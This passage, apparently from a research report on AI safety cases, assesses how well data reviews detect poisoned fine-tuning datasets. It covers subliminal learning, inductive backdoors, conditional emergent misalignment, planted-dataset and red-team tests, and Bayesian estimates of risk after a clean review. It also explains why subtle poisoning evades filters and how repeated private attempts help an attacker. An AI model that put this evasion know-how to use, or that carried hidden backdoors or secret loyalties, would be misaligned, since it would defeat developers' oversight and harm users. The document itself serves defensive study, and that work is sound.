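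On the researchers' own datasets, no filter in the main comparison flagged more than 6% of the rows. The basic filters flagged clean data at about the same rate as poisoned data, so a flag from them was almost no evidence that a row was bad. The basic judge flagged a smaller share of the poisoned data than of the clean data, though that comparison is rough because the judge writes new criteria for each dataset. The main results also don't include a false-alarm rate for the informed judge on clean data, so they don't show whether its best figure, 5.8% for the United Kingdom, reflects any ability to detect poisoned data.

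The rows that the informed judge removed from the United Kingdom set suggest a little of both. A party checklist that included "bin liners" and a condolence that began "Oh, love" do sound British. A third row only named Charlotte Brontë, correctly, as the author of *Jane Eyre*.

Removing the flagged rows made little difference to the models. Models trained on the data that the informed judge had passed named the target in 48% of answers on average, compared with 56% when the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the rows. Models trained on clean data named it in 0.25%. Having another model paraphrase every answer worked best, but the rate was still 36%.

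The filters might look better in other circumstances. Before the test, the researchers had removed every row that a judge built on the same GPT-5.1-mini connected with the target, so a second reading by a similar judge was bound to find little. The low rates therefore apply to data already cleaned of visible signs, as a careful attacker would clean it. They are weaker evidence about accidental effects, where nobody has cleaned the data in advance and a reader may have more to notice.

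### What a hint can do

The Israeli-dishes set is the clearest example of how a hint can help. Counting words caught none of the bad rows, presumably because they used ordinary words at ordinary rates, but a judge told what the rows had in common caught them all. The information that identified them was in the meaning of the text, as it is in the New Zealand recipes.

The hint was at least as detailed for the researchers' own sets, but it barely helped. Knowing that a temperature conversion came from an admirer of Ronald Reagan doesn't help a reader find any sign of Reagan in it. So knowing what to look for can help reviewers find implied content they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't help them detect a statistical trace by reading.

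A program can partly learn to recognise the trace in the data. Draganov and colleagues trained a small model to sort rows into five classes, clean or one of the four targets. They used labelled examples from the same datasets it would later filter, which a real defender would not have. The model was 30% to 40% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the effect for Stalin, but models still named the other targets in 34% to 56% of answers.

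### Reviewers without a hint

Draganov and colleagues tested the datasets from Betley and colleagues only with informed filters, so the 100% scores don't show what a reviewer without a hint would have caught.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, came closer to that position. They collected eight harmful fine-tuning datasets, chosen because a standard content filter passed them, and five benign ones. An auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4 examined each dataset 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. Its general instructions didn't specify which attack to expect.

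When the auditor could only read the data, it caught 23% of the harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and 43% at a 5% rate. With a full set of tools, including access to the trained model, it caught 56% at the 1% rate. These percentages are less precise than they look, because a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in a hundred audits, and those audits covered only five different benign datasets.

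The auditor's failures had more than one cause. It missed one harmful set because it read too few rows. Only 1% of the rows in that set were bad. The auditor could request one row at a time and usually stopped after about 20 steps, and a random sample of 20 rows would include no bad row 82% of the time. When Egler and colleagues had other models summarise every row, the auditor began to catch this set.

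The dataset with the lowest detection rate contained number sequences from a misaligned model, an example of subliminal learning. When the auditor did flag it, often the reason was that the instruction to give "just the numbers" looked like an attempt to get around safety training. That suspicion had little to do with the trait in the numbers, and a benign dataset with the same instruction might well have raised it too.

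### Human readers

Draganov and colleagues thought the rows in *Phantom Transfer* looked benign, but they didn't formally test whether other people could spot anything the filters had missed.

The study by Ye and colleagues partly fills this gap. Machine-learning researchers scored 63% on its 64 datasets, little better than guessing, while a frontier language model scored 86%. If we assume that each answer was either worked out correctly or guessed, the researchers worked out about 26% of their answers and the model about 72%.

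Even the model's score isn't an estimate of how often a routine review would detect a problem. Every dataset had side effects, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The readers also chose from a limited set of answers, whereas a reviewer of real data has to think of the behaviour unprompted. The result does suggest that a developer shouldn't check a model judge against human readers on the assumption that the humans are more reliable. The developer also shouldn't assume that a larger judge is better, since Ye and colleagues found that accuracy didn't reliably improve with model size.

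### Mixed datasets and statistical tools

In the main *Phantom Transfer* sets, every row came from the biased model. Real training data would probably mix such rows with others, which might weaken the effect but would also leave less for a reviewer to find. The researchers built one mixed set of 50,000 rows, half of them clean, for a conditional version in which the model favours Catholicism when Reagan is mentioned. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped that effect, and audits of the trained models did worse on it than on the unconditional version.

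Later work has produced better tools for finding statistical traces. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) instructed a model to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully anyway. The model then gave ordinary advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Two model judges, which knew both candidate instructions, had to tell its answers from those of a normal model.

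Amram measured success with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a judge finds a random batch of answers from the secretly hostile model more suspicious than a random batch from the normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. With 30 answers per batch, the two judges scored 0.48 and 0.36, so reading with a hint failed again.

Amram used a language model differently and scored 0.94. The method relied on a base model, which is pretrained but not post-trained, to calculate how probable each answer was after a description of a secretly hostile assistant and after a neutral description. The two probabilities differ very little for a single answer, but the differences add up over many answers. In a similar test, which compared number sequences from two models, one with a strong preference for owls and the other for trains, the AUC rose from 0.62 for one sequence to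 0.96 for 30.

To use this method in a data review, reviewers need a list of specific suspicions to compare. A vague description of an assistant with some hidden intention also picked out the owl lover, so that description mostly detected that the model had received some special instruction. The experiments used small models of about seven billion parameters and gave them traits through a prompt instead of training. A trace can also be present in data without affecting models trained on it. When Amram trained new models on the owl lover's numbers, they did not develop a particular preference for owls.

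*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a piece of text that would explain the dataset, without needing a list of suspicions. In the standard setting, it reliably finds readable prompts that name the trait. It also works when the trace data is mixed with unrelated data, and on selected subsets of real preference data, which records which of two answers people or models judged better. The search uses the model that generated the data, so a developer may need good provenance records to run it.

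*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no sign of the trait in a model's internal activity as it processed the data. Gradients, which show how training on the data would change the model, revealed part of the trait in some cases, but nothing when the trait came from a prompt. The researchers doubted they would have recognised the signal without already knowing what the trait was.

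Statistical traces can therefore sometimes be detected. A developer that says its review covers them should name the statistical method it used and give that method's measured detection rate.

These tests also leave a gap, because the sets from Betley and colleagues may not be inductive backdoors in the strict sense, where the trigger is absent from the training data. To make a clean reference for those sets, Draganov and colleagues removed the bad rows using rules based on features such as answer tags and dates, which suggests that the triggers were present. A strict inductive backdoor might have no bad rows to remove. The share of bad rows that a reviewer catches would then be undefined, and only a verdict on the whole dataset could be right or wrong.

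### Testing a review with planted datasets

A developer can measure what its own data review can detect by planting test datasets in it. One team must prepare the datasets and keep the answer key, and a second team must review them.

The planting team starts with the behaviours that the safety case is meant to rule out. For each behaviour it should use several kinds of dataset, including conventional backdoors, implied content and statistical traces, because a review may catch nearly all of one kind and none of another. The team then trains a model on each dataset to confirm that the behaviour appears. Egler and colleagues confirmed every attack in this way before including it, and Ye and colleagues kept a dataset only if the behaviour became clearly more frequent than before training. Without this check, a reviewer might be penalised for passing harmless data. The behaviour itself can be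 trivial, such as printing a fixed phrase, as long as it is no easier to notice in the data than the behaviour that worries the developer.

Each planted dataset needs at least one clean counterpart with the same subject, format and apparent source. Otherwise the reviewers may learn to spot the planting team's style. The clean datasets are also used to measure the false-alarm rate, which should be measured as carefully as the detection rate because nearly all the datasets a developer reviews will be clean. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a thousand clean datasets would produce 50 investigations, and reviewers with that workload may start approving datasets without enough scrutiny.

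The test should be blind. Ideally the test datasets arrive in the ordinary queue, and the reviewers don't know how many there are or even that a test is under way. They should have the same time, tools and coverage as usual. If they normally read 200 rows of each dataset, a test in which they read every row won't show what their normal review can detect. The planting team must also make sure that no test dataset can reach a real training run, since training on one that works would give the model a real backdoor.

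One group of reviewers then works without hints, while another knows which behaviour to look for. The result without hints is normally the one that belongs in a safety case. The difference between the groups shows how much the developer could gain by giving its reviewers a list of specific behaviours. If that difference is large, the developer can add such a list to its routine review and test the review again with the list. However, a longer list raises more false alarms. If checking for one behaviour raises a false alarm on 1% of clean datasets, then checking for 50, with independent errors, would raise at least one on about 40% of them.

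Reviewers should judge each dataset as a whole, using a rule fixed before the test. The number of flagged rows can mislead in both directions. A filter that flags 5% of a 52,000-row dataset produces 2,600 flagged rows, but that count is not evidence against the dataset if the filter also flags 2,600 rows in its clean partner. And a filter that catches only one bad row in a thousand could still expose a whole dataset if it almost never flagged a clean row. Amram's results show how weak evidence from single rows can add up to a strong verdict.

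Reviewers should also record their reasons. A reviewer who correctly flags one dataset for an irrelevant reason, like the auditor's suspicion of "just the numbers", may not catch the next one. Reasons also help when a reviewer names a behaviour that isn't on the answer key, since it may be a second, real effect of the same data. Ye and colleagues met this problem in their own scoring.

If single verdicts vary a lot, pooling them may help. When Egler and colleagues gave a final auditor the reports of ten earlier audits, it caught 49% of harmful cases without a false alarm, compared with 6% for a single auditor with the same tools. In both setups, auditors could question the trained model as well as read the data, so a developer would have to check whether pooling helps as much when auditors can only read the data.

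### Red team against blue team

A planted test shows how well a review detects problems in the datasets that the planting team thought of. A determined attacker would study the review for weak points. METR recommended a modest version of such an attack when it suggested that Anthropic try to get something past its own scan of training environments.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, proposes a fuller exercise in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. A red team tries to poison a model and a blue team tries to detect the poisoning. The red team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use. Forethought is mainly worried about secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves a particular person or group, but it suggests that a harmless fixed phrase can stand in for the misbehaviour so that researchers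 can concentrate on detection.

The blue team sets up the best current filters and audits, then freezes them. If the red team can't beat these, the organisers gradually give it more power. It may insert more data at any stage of training, make repeated attempts against the frozen filters, or look inside the half-trained model. Once the red team succeeds, its method is frozen, and the blue team improves its defences until it wins reliably. The red team then tries again. If the blue team can't win with better techniques alone, the organisers give it more power too, for instance by keeping the details of its filters secret or tracking where data came from.

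For a safety case, the most useful result is the conditions under which the red team began to succeed. A report that the red team got nothing past the filter means little unless the developer also says whether the team could test drafts against the filter first. If the team succeeded only when it could, the review depends on keeping the filter secret, and the safety case has to show that attackers, including company insiders, couldn't get access to it.

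Forethought also separates companies that keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data from those that don't. In this exercise, only companies with such a record can rely on a data review, because without one an attacker can add data that no reviewer sees. Forethought would currently put about 55% of research effort into the case without a record and 40% into the case with one, partly because companies may not have such records in time.

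The exercise improves a review but doesn't give a fair estimate of its new detection rate, because by the end the blue team has adjusted its filters to the red team's datasets. The planting team should therefore hold back some datasets that neither the red team nor the blue team has seen, and use those for the final measurement.

### What 60 successes prove

Suppose that a developer plants 60 bad datasets and its reviewers flag every one. Their true miss rate could still be above zero, since they may have been lucky. If they miss a share *m* of such datasets, and each dataset is an independent trial, the chance of no misses in 60 is (1 − *m*)^60. This chance falls to 5% when

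*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If the miss rate were higher than about 5%, the test would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. It produced none, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than that.

After *n* trials without a miss, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Twenty planted datasets give a bound of about 14% (the approximation gives 15%), and it takes 300 to reach 1%. A single miss in 60 would raise the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. If the reviewers also raise no false alarms on 60 clean datasets, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 5% on their false-alarm rate. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates.

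The shortcut also works for rows. A reader who finds nothing wrong in 300 random rows can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the dataset is bad, provided they would recognise any bad row. In a dataset the size of Alpaca, 1% is still 520 rows. The calculation is useless for a strict inductive backdoor, because there may be no bad row to recognise.

The bound depends heavily on the trials being independent. Sixty datasets made from one recipe with small wording changes are closer to one trial than to 60. The same applies to repeated reviews of one dataset, which measure the reviewers' consistency but provide little evidence of how they would handle a different dataset.

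The bound also doesn't protect against a blind spot. Suppose the reviewers always miss one kind of dataset but catch all others, and that kind makes up a twentieth of the pool from which the planting team draws at random. There is a 4.6% chance that none of the 60 datasets will be of that kind, in which case the reviewers will get a perfect score. An attacker who knew about the blind spot would use only that kind and succeed every time, even though the reviewers' average miss rate is 5%. A developer should therefore report results for each kind separately, although this makes the bounds weaker. If the 60 datasets are split evenly between four kinds, a perfect score limits the miss rate for each kind only to about 18%.

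A test with planted backdoors puts no bound on the miss rate for kinds of backdoor that were not planted. Catching 60 out of 60 conventional backdoors shows that reviewers can find a trigger that appears next to its behaviour. They might still miss an inductive backdoor, such as the one in the New Zealand recipes, where the data don't show the two together.

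## How often harmless-looking data changes a model's behaviour

A model's safety after a clean review depends partly on how risky its data was beforehand. A developer therefore needs a starting probability, the chance before the review that training on the data will give the model the behaviour in question. Accidents and attacks need separate figures, because the chance of an accident depends on what ordinary data tends to do to a model, whereas an attacker picks data for its effect.

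The behaviour also needs to be defined, because an unintended habit and a harmful act that occurs only after a trigger have very different probabilities. Evidence about unintended habits is much easier to find.

### Common quirks and rarer harms

Unintended behaviours are common even in released models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for behaviours that models use in the wrong context, such as refusals. Each of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed in at least four of the five categories. In the refusal category, four models failed on all of the search's outputs, while Opus 4.5 failed on 1%. Small changes in wording made little difference to the failures. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) attribute such behaviours to training data that varies in format and style from one chunk to the next.

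These percentages are success rates for a tool that was looking for failures, so ordinary users would see failures far less often. They still imply that, if "hidden behaviour" includes any conditional quirk, the probability that a model has some is close to 100% before any data review, and a clean review can do little to lower it.

Harmful changes are harder to count. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was scored as misaligned after fine-tuning on several real, benign datasets, using the scoring method from the original work on emergent misalignment. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that this method overestimates the problem because it counts several types of response that don't fit the definition of emergent misalignment. They didn't think this invalidated their result. A starting probability taken from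 automatic scores is therefore likely to be too high, and a developer should read a sample of the answers before using it.

### How brittle is weird generalization?

*Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle* (2026), an extended replication of Betley and colleagues' work, confirmed that weird generalization occurs, but only for specific models and datasets. Simple prompt-based changes to the training removed it.

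Whether harmless-looking data changes a model's behaviour depends on the specific model and dataset. If most combinations produce nothing strange, a developer who picks data for ordinary reasons is unlikely to cause such a change by accident. But a result for one model is weak evidence about the next, so a developer can't reuse a low rate from an older model without some argument that the two respond alike.

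The prompt-based remedy needs more care, because an effect can persist even when the usual tests no longer detect it. Dubiński and colleagues studied three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to standard test questions, but misaligned answers returned when the researchers adjusted the questions to resemble the training data.

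In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. It gave normal suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

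A larger experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The coding prompt in the table only told the model to write its answer as Python code, and the questions had nothing to do with programming.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, no added prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
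| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of bad data from 90% to 20% hardly changed the result under the coding prompt. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. On a few questions, the model behaved worse at an intermediate share than at a higher one. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code didn't remove the conditional misbehaviour either.

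These results bear on Anthropic's argument that clean data would outweigh subtle poison. Clean data did outweigh the bad data on ordinary questions, but not when the prompt resembled the bad data, which is the situation that matters for a backdoor. The experiments don't refute Anthropic's argument, since 5% is a huge share of a frontier model's training data and insecure code is far from subtle. But they show that good average behaviour after dilution is poor evidence that dilution worked.

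After inoculation prompting, the misbehaviour likewise returned when the model was given the inoculation prompt or innocent prompts of similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Training the model on its own outputs and including reasoning in the training examples each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it. *Inoculation Adapters* also reports surprising backdoors in its extended tests with more than one wording of the inoculation prompt.

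A developer who cites a prompt-based change as the reason for a low starting probability should say which prompts it used to check the result. If none of them resembled the training data, the change may have turned a general problem into a conditional one. Most of the bad data in these experiments was visibly bad, so they are better evidence of what happens to a bad behaviour after a model has learned it than of how often harmless data teaches one.

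### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

If researchers could predict spread, a developer could calculate the starting probability instead of guessing it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) made some progress on this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on either unsafe or sycophantic answers to questions from one field, such as medicine. They then measured how often each model gave the same kind of answer in that field and in others, such as cooking or home repairs.

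The two rates followed a simple rule:

probit(rate outside the field) ≈ *α* + *β* × probit(rate inside the field)

The probit function converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The intercept *α* and the slope *β* depend on the pair of fields. With invented values of *α* = −1 and *β* = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs about 31% of the time, because −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which converts back to 31%. If the medical rate fell to 50%, the home-repair rate would fall to 16%.

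The researchers pooled the five models and fitted one line to each of 14 pairs of fields. Every line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). Predicting a model left out of the fit is harder and closer to what a developer needs. The median R² for those predictions was 0.94 for sycophantic answers but only 0.67 for unsafe ones. Some models also departed from the common pattern. When trained on extreme sports advice and tested on medical questions, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

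Sycophancy spread almost completely, with rates outside the training field roughly equal to those inside it, whichever layers the researchers trained. A developer who finds a little sycophancy in one field should therefore expect it everywhere. Unsafe advice spread less, and the researchers could reduce its spread further by training only the last few layers. Common precautions such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, barely changed how steeply the rate outside the field rose with the rate inside it. They reduced spread mostly by making the model learn less.

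*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) predicts spread before training. The researchers averaged the original model's internal activity over the training prompts, then measured how far the activity on each test prompt lay from that average. After training, prompts closer to the average produced more "evil" answers. The mean rank correlation over 12 settings was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 would mean no relationship. This fits what Dubiński and colleagues saw, since maritime questions are closer to fish recipes than general questions are.

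Neither method yet gives a starting probability for harmless-looking data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on answers that openly showed the trait, so they could count how often it appeared inside the field and calculate the expected rate elsewhere. In the New Zealand recipe example, the rate of bad behaviour inside the field is zero, so the formula would predict almost no change. This would be the same mistake as inferring from clean data that the model's behaviour won't change.

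The formula also requires somebody to name the trait and the second field in advance, and both are unknown for an inductive backdoor. Distance in the model's internal activity partly avoids this problem, because a tester can measure it for any prompt. A request for a December menu is probably close to the other recipe requests, so a tester who worked outwards from the training data would have a fair chance of reaching it. But the published correlation comes from harmful training data, and it predicts where a known effect will be strongest, not whether an effect exists.

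### Why narrow training has broad effects

A theoretical result suggests that fine-tuning normally has some effect on a model's outputs for inputs outside the fine-tuning set. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, centres on "spillover", which is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on those inputs.

A toy model shows how harmless-looking data can change a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs. Suppose a model has two weights, both 0, and predicts by multiplying each of an input's two features by its weight and adding the results. It is fine-tuned on a single example with features (1, 0) and target 2. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the first weight to 2, which fits the example, and leaves the second at 0 because the example's second feature is 0. The prediction for an unrelated input with features (0.5, 3) also changes,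 from 0 to 1, because it uses the first weight too. The prediction for (0, 3) stays at 0 because its first feature is 0.

Large models work similarly, with many more directions. Each fine-tuning example pushes the weights in particular directions, and together these form what Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space. Other inputs change if their outputs are sensitive to the same directions. The researchers measure this sensitivity with the tangent-space overlap, *γ*. Its square is the average squared change in the other outputs for a unit step in the direction that affects them least. They prove that

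spillover ≥ *c* × (*γr*/*σ*)²

where *r* is the model's total error on the fine-tuning examples before training, *σ* is the greatest sensitivity of its outputs on those examples to a change in the weights, and *c* is a constant. If every unrelated input in the toy model has 0.5 as its first feature, then *γ* = 0.5, *r* = 2 and *σ* = 1. The bracket equals 1. With *c* = ½, the formula gives a spillover of 0.5, which is exactly right because each prediction has moved by 1.

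A small change to the weights during fine-tuning does not by itself guarantee small effects elsewhere. The proof assumes that the weights move very little, and spillover still occurs. A developer who exempts minor training runs from testing, as Anthropic suggested for very small "patch" runs, therefore needs another reason to expect no side effects.

The result concerns the size of the average change, not whether the change is good or bad, so it doesn't give a probability of harm. A backdoor that affects one prompt in a million would barely alter the average. The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because more examples add more directions and the least influential one sets *γ*. Awasthi and colleagues proved the theorem for squared error, not the loss normally used to train language models, and tested it on linear and simple non-linear models.

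In those tests, the overlap tracked spillover, but the distance between inputs did not predict it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* had success with distance, but it measured the distance between patterns of activity inside a language model rather than between raw inputs, so the results need not conflict. The tests suggest that two prompts can look unrelated to a reader and still depend on the same weights.

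### The dispute over subliminal learning

If subliminal learning is a general effect, it would raise the starting probability for any dataset that another model wrote. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is not general.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune a model with relatively little compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank limits how complex the resulting change can be. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights and has no such limit.

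Nief and colleagues repeated the experiments in which a teacher model's number sequences pass on its preference for an animal to a student model, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B. The effect generally grew with the rank of the student's adapter up to a peak, then shrank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. The researchers propose that at some ranks the adapter can match the teacher's digits only by also taking on the teacher's preference.

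The findings on context matter more for a safety case. A model trained on the wolf lover's numbers under a system prompt introducing it as ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt. The figure was 0.9% with the default Qwen prompt and 13.0% with no prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. The effect is fragile, since changing one sentence removes it, but this also means that the model has a hidden preference with a trigger, and a tester who used the wrong prompt would have declared it clean.

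There is also evidence that the title claims too much. In the 2025 experiments that Nief and colleagues followed, Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those results depend on LoRA. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the few places in the data where teacher and student would have chosen different tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Hiding those places during training removed the effect. This locates the signal in the data, though LoRA could still play a role.

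The experiments with LoRA ranks also used number sequences and simple preferences. The *Phantom Transfer* datasets contained ordinary short answers, so the same explanation may not apply to them. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning seems to matter little for traits that the training answers show openly. For one model, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slopes for unsafe advice under the two methods differed by at most 0.13.

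Present evidence gives developers who use full fine-tuning some reason to lower their estimate for subliminal transfer, at least from number-like data. Developers who use LoRA don't have that reason, because the effect can still affect their models even if it is an artefact of LoRA. Both groups need to name their fine-tuning method in the safety case, as well as stating that they reviewed the data.

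### A starting probability for accidents

None of these studies measures how often an ordinary, harmless-looking dataset gives a model a harmful conditional behaviour. The 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues kept came from a deliberate search for side effects, so using them to estimate the risk of an average dataset would give too high a figure.

A developer's own history is a better starting point for estimating this rate. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned models on 40 comparable datasets, investigated each resulting model, and found no harmful conditional behaviour. By the formula for trials without a miss, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 7% per dataset. This bound covers only behaviours that the investigations would have found, and it assumes that the next dataset resembles the earlier ones. Anthropic's business-skills dataset is a reason for caution about both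 limitations.

Small rates also add up, because a production model trains on many datasets. If each of 30 datasets independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful conditional behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 3%. At 1% per dataset, it is 26%. A developer without a usable history can run the calculation with both rates. If the safety case holds at 3% but fails at 26%, the developer should state that its conclusion depends on a guess.

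Inoculation prompts, blocks of data with their own format, and text from a model with known problems are all reasons to raise the starting figure for a dataset. Long experience with similar data on a closely related model is a reason to lower it.

A slight fault in model-written text might grow as each generation of models trains on the output of the last. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) by giving models traits such as sycophancy, misalignment or superstitious optimism and then training new models on their output, cycle after cycle. With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the training text consisted of free-standing documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. The study counted a trait as having grown if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later.

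Trait growth was also very sensitive to the amount of data. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but disappeared when it was trained on 26. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and some eventually answered mainly in emojis, a change people would notice.

The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model and rewarded its own style of answer, but mostly didn't when each cycle restarted from the original model. A developer can therefore put a low probability on runaway growth if it restarts from a clean base, and a higher one if it keeps training the same model on preferences for its own output. Traits can still persist in both cases. Some lasted at least 20 cycles without growing, so the habits of the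 earlier models behind Opus 4.6's transcripts could plausibly have persisted too. Because Roe and colleagues planted each trait openly, the figure of 12 in 270 doesn't measure how often harmless-looking data changes a model's behaviour.

### A starting probability for an attack

Brittleness protects against accidents because most datasets do nothing. It protects much less against an attacker who can test datasets privately and keep one that works. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing the desired behaviour, the chance of at least one success after *k* attempts is

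1 − 0.98^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% for 50 attempts and 95% for 150. A developer who concludes from the 2% figure that the attack is unlikely to work is assuming that the attacker will try only once.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. If a model isn't susceptible, every attempt on it may fail, and Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning at all in Llama 3.1. Where the effect occurred, they found that its strength depended much more on the random seed used to generate the data than on the training seed. Fresh datasets would therefore give an attacker new chances to succeed, though the study didn't measure how many attempts an attacker would need. The finding also helps a defender, because it suggests that a trial model trained on the actual dataset would respond much as the production model will,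 if the method and the prompts match.

Brittleness still hinders the attacker later, because the dataset has to work in the developer's training run, on a model the attacker may never have seen, alongside other data and with unknown settings. An effect that depends on a particular model, LoRA rank or system prompt may not appear there. The probability of a successful attack therefore has four factors: the probability that somebody tries, that they find a dataset that works in their own tests, that they get it into the training set, and that the effect also appears in the developer's run.

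If, for illustration, these have probabilities of 5%, 20%, 95% and 10%, their product is about 0.1%. If the attacker had only one private attempt, the third probability would be 2% and the product 0.002%, so being able to retry makes the attack nearly 50 times more likely. If the attacker can also test on the same model and settings that the developer will use, the last probability rises from 10% to 80% and the product rises to about 0.8%.

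Who could do that depends on the developer. An employee might have the access, and so might an outsider if the developer fine-tunes a published open-weight model with a standard recipe. Keeping the base model and training settings private lowers the last factor, and a verifiable chain of custody lowers the second. Neither defence changes the probability of an accident, so a developer that adds the two starting probabilities together before choosing its defences won't be able to tell which one they reduced.

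## Calculating how much a clean review should count

Once a developer has a starting probability, it can calculate how far a clean review should lower that probability. The calculation needs the review's detection rate, *d*, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, both measured on whole datasets. Here, a bad dataset is one that would give the model a hidden behaviour. A review is clean if the reviewers finish without flagging the dataset.

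A bad dataset gets a clean review when the reviewers miss it, which has probability 1 − *d*. A harmless dataset gets one when they raise no false alarm, which has probability 1 − *f*. The likelihood ratio of a clean review is therefore

*L* = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

Doctors use the same formula to interpret a negative test, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains. According to *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, the ratio doesn't depend on how common the disease is. A developer can therefore measure both rates on planted datasets, half of them bad, then apply the ratio to real datasets, where hardly any are bad. This works only if the planted datasets are the same kinds as the real ones.

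Bayes' theorem combines the ratio with the starting probability, *p*:

probability after a clean review = *pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, the answer is close to *p* × *L*, so an *L* of 0.1 cuts the risk to about a tenth of *p*. Since people will disagree about *p*, a developer should publish *L* separately so readers can use their own *p*.

### Three illustrations

In this example, 1,000 of 100,000 datasets are bad, so the starting probability that a dataset is bad is 1%. The review has a 5% false-alarm rate, so 94,050 of the 99,000 harmless datasets pass. The detection rates in the table are invented.

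| Illustration | Detection rate | Bad datasets that pass | *L* | Probability after a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong review | 90% | 100 | 0.105 | 0.11% |
| Weak review | 6% | 940 | 0.989 | 0.99% |
| Mixed review | 95% for half the bad datasets, 5% for the rest | 500 | 0.526 | 0.53% |

The strong review cuts the risk to roughly a tenth. The weak review changes almost nothing, because its reviewers flag bad datasets barely more often than harmless ones. Its 6% rate is close to the informed judge's best result on the *Phantom Transfer* sets, but the judge's rate was for rows rather than datasets.

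The mixed review is probably the most realistic. Half of its bad datasets are visible, meaning a good reviewer can recognise something in them, such as a trigger next to its behaviour. The other half are subtle, and reviewers flag them no more often than harmless data. Of the 500 bad datasets that pass, 25 are visible and 475 are subtle. Reviewers who caught every visible dataset would stop only those 25, lowering the probability from 0.53% to 0.50%, which is still about half the original 1%.

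An attacker who knows how the review works can do better than an even mix by making every dataset subtle. The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate, *L* is 1, and a clean review doesn't change the estimated risk of an attack. The same review can therefore be some evidence against accidental problems even when it is no evidence against a well-informed attacker.

False alarms have little effect on these results as long as the detection rate is much higher than the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms, the strong review would leave a probability of 0.10% instead of 0.11%. False alarms matter much more when reviewers flag something. In the strong review, reviewers flag 900 bad datasets and 4,950 harmless ones, so a flagged dataset has only a 15% chance of being bad.

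### Rates for rows and rates for datasets

Most of the published detection rates for filters count rows, and a developer can't put those straight into the formula. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of bad rows and never raises a false alarm, but reads only 200 rows of a dataset in which one row in a thousand is bad. The chance of catching the dataset is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)^200 ≈ 16%.

A clean review then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.84%. A developer who used a 90% detection rate would have calculated 0.10%.

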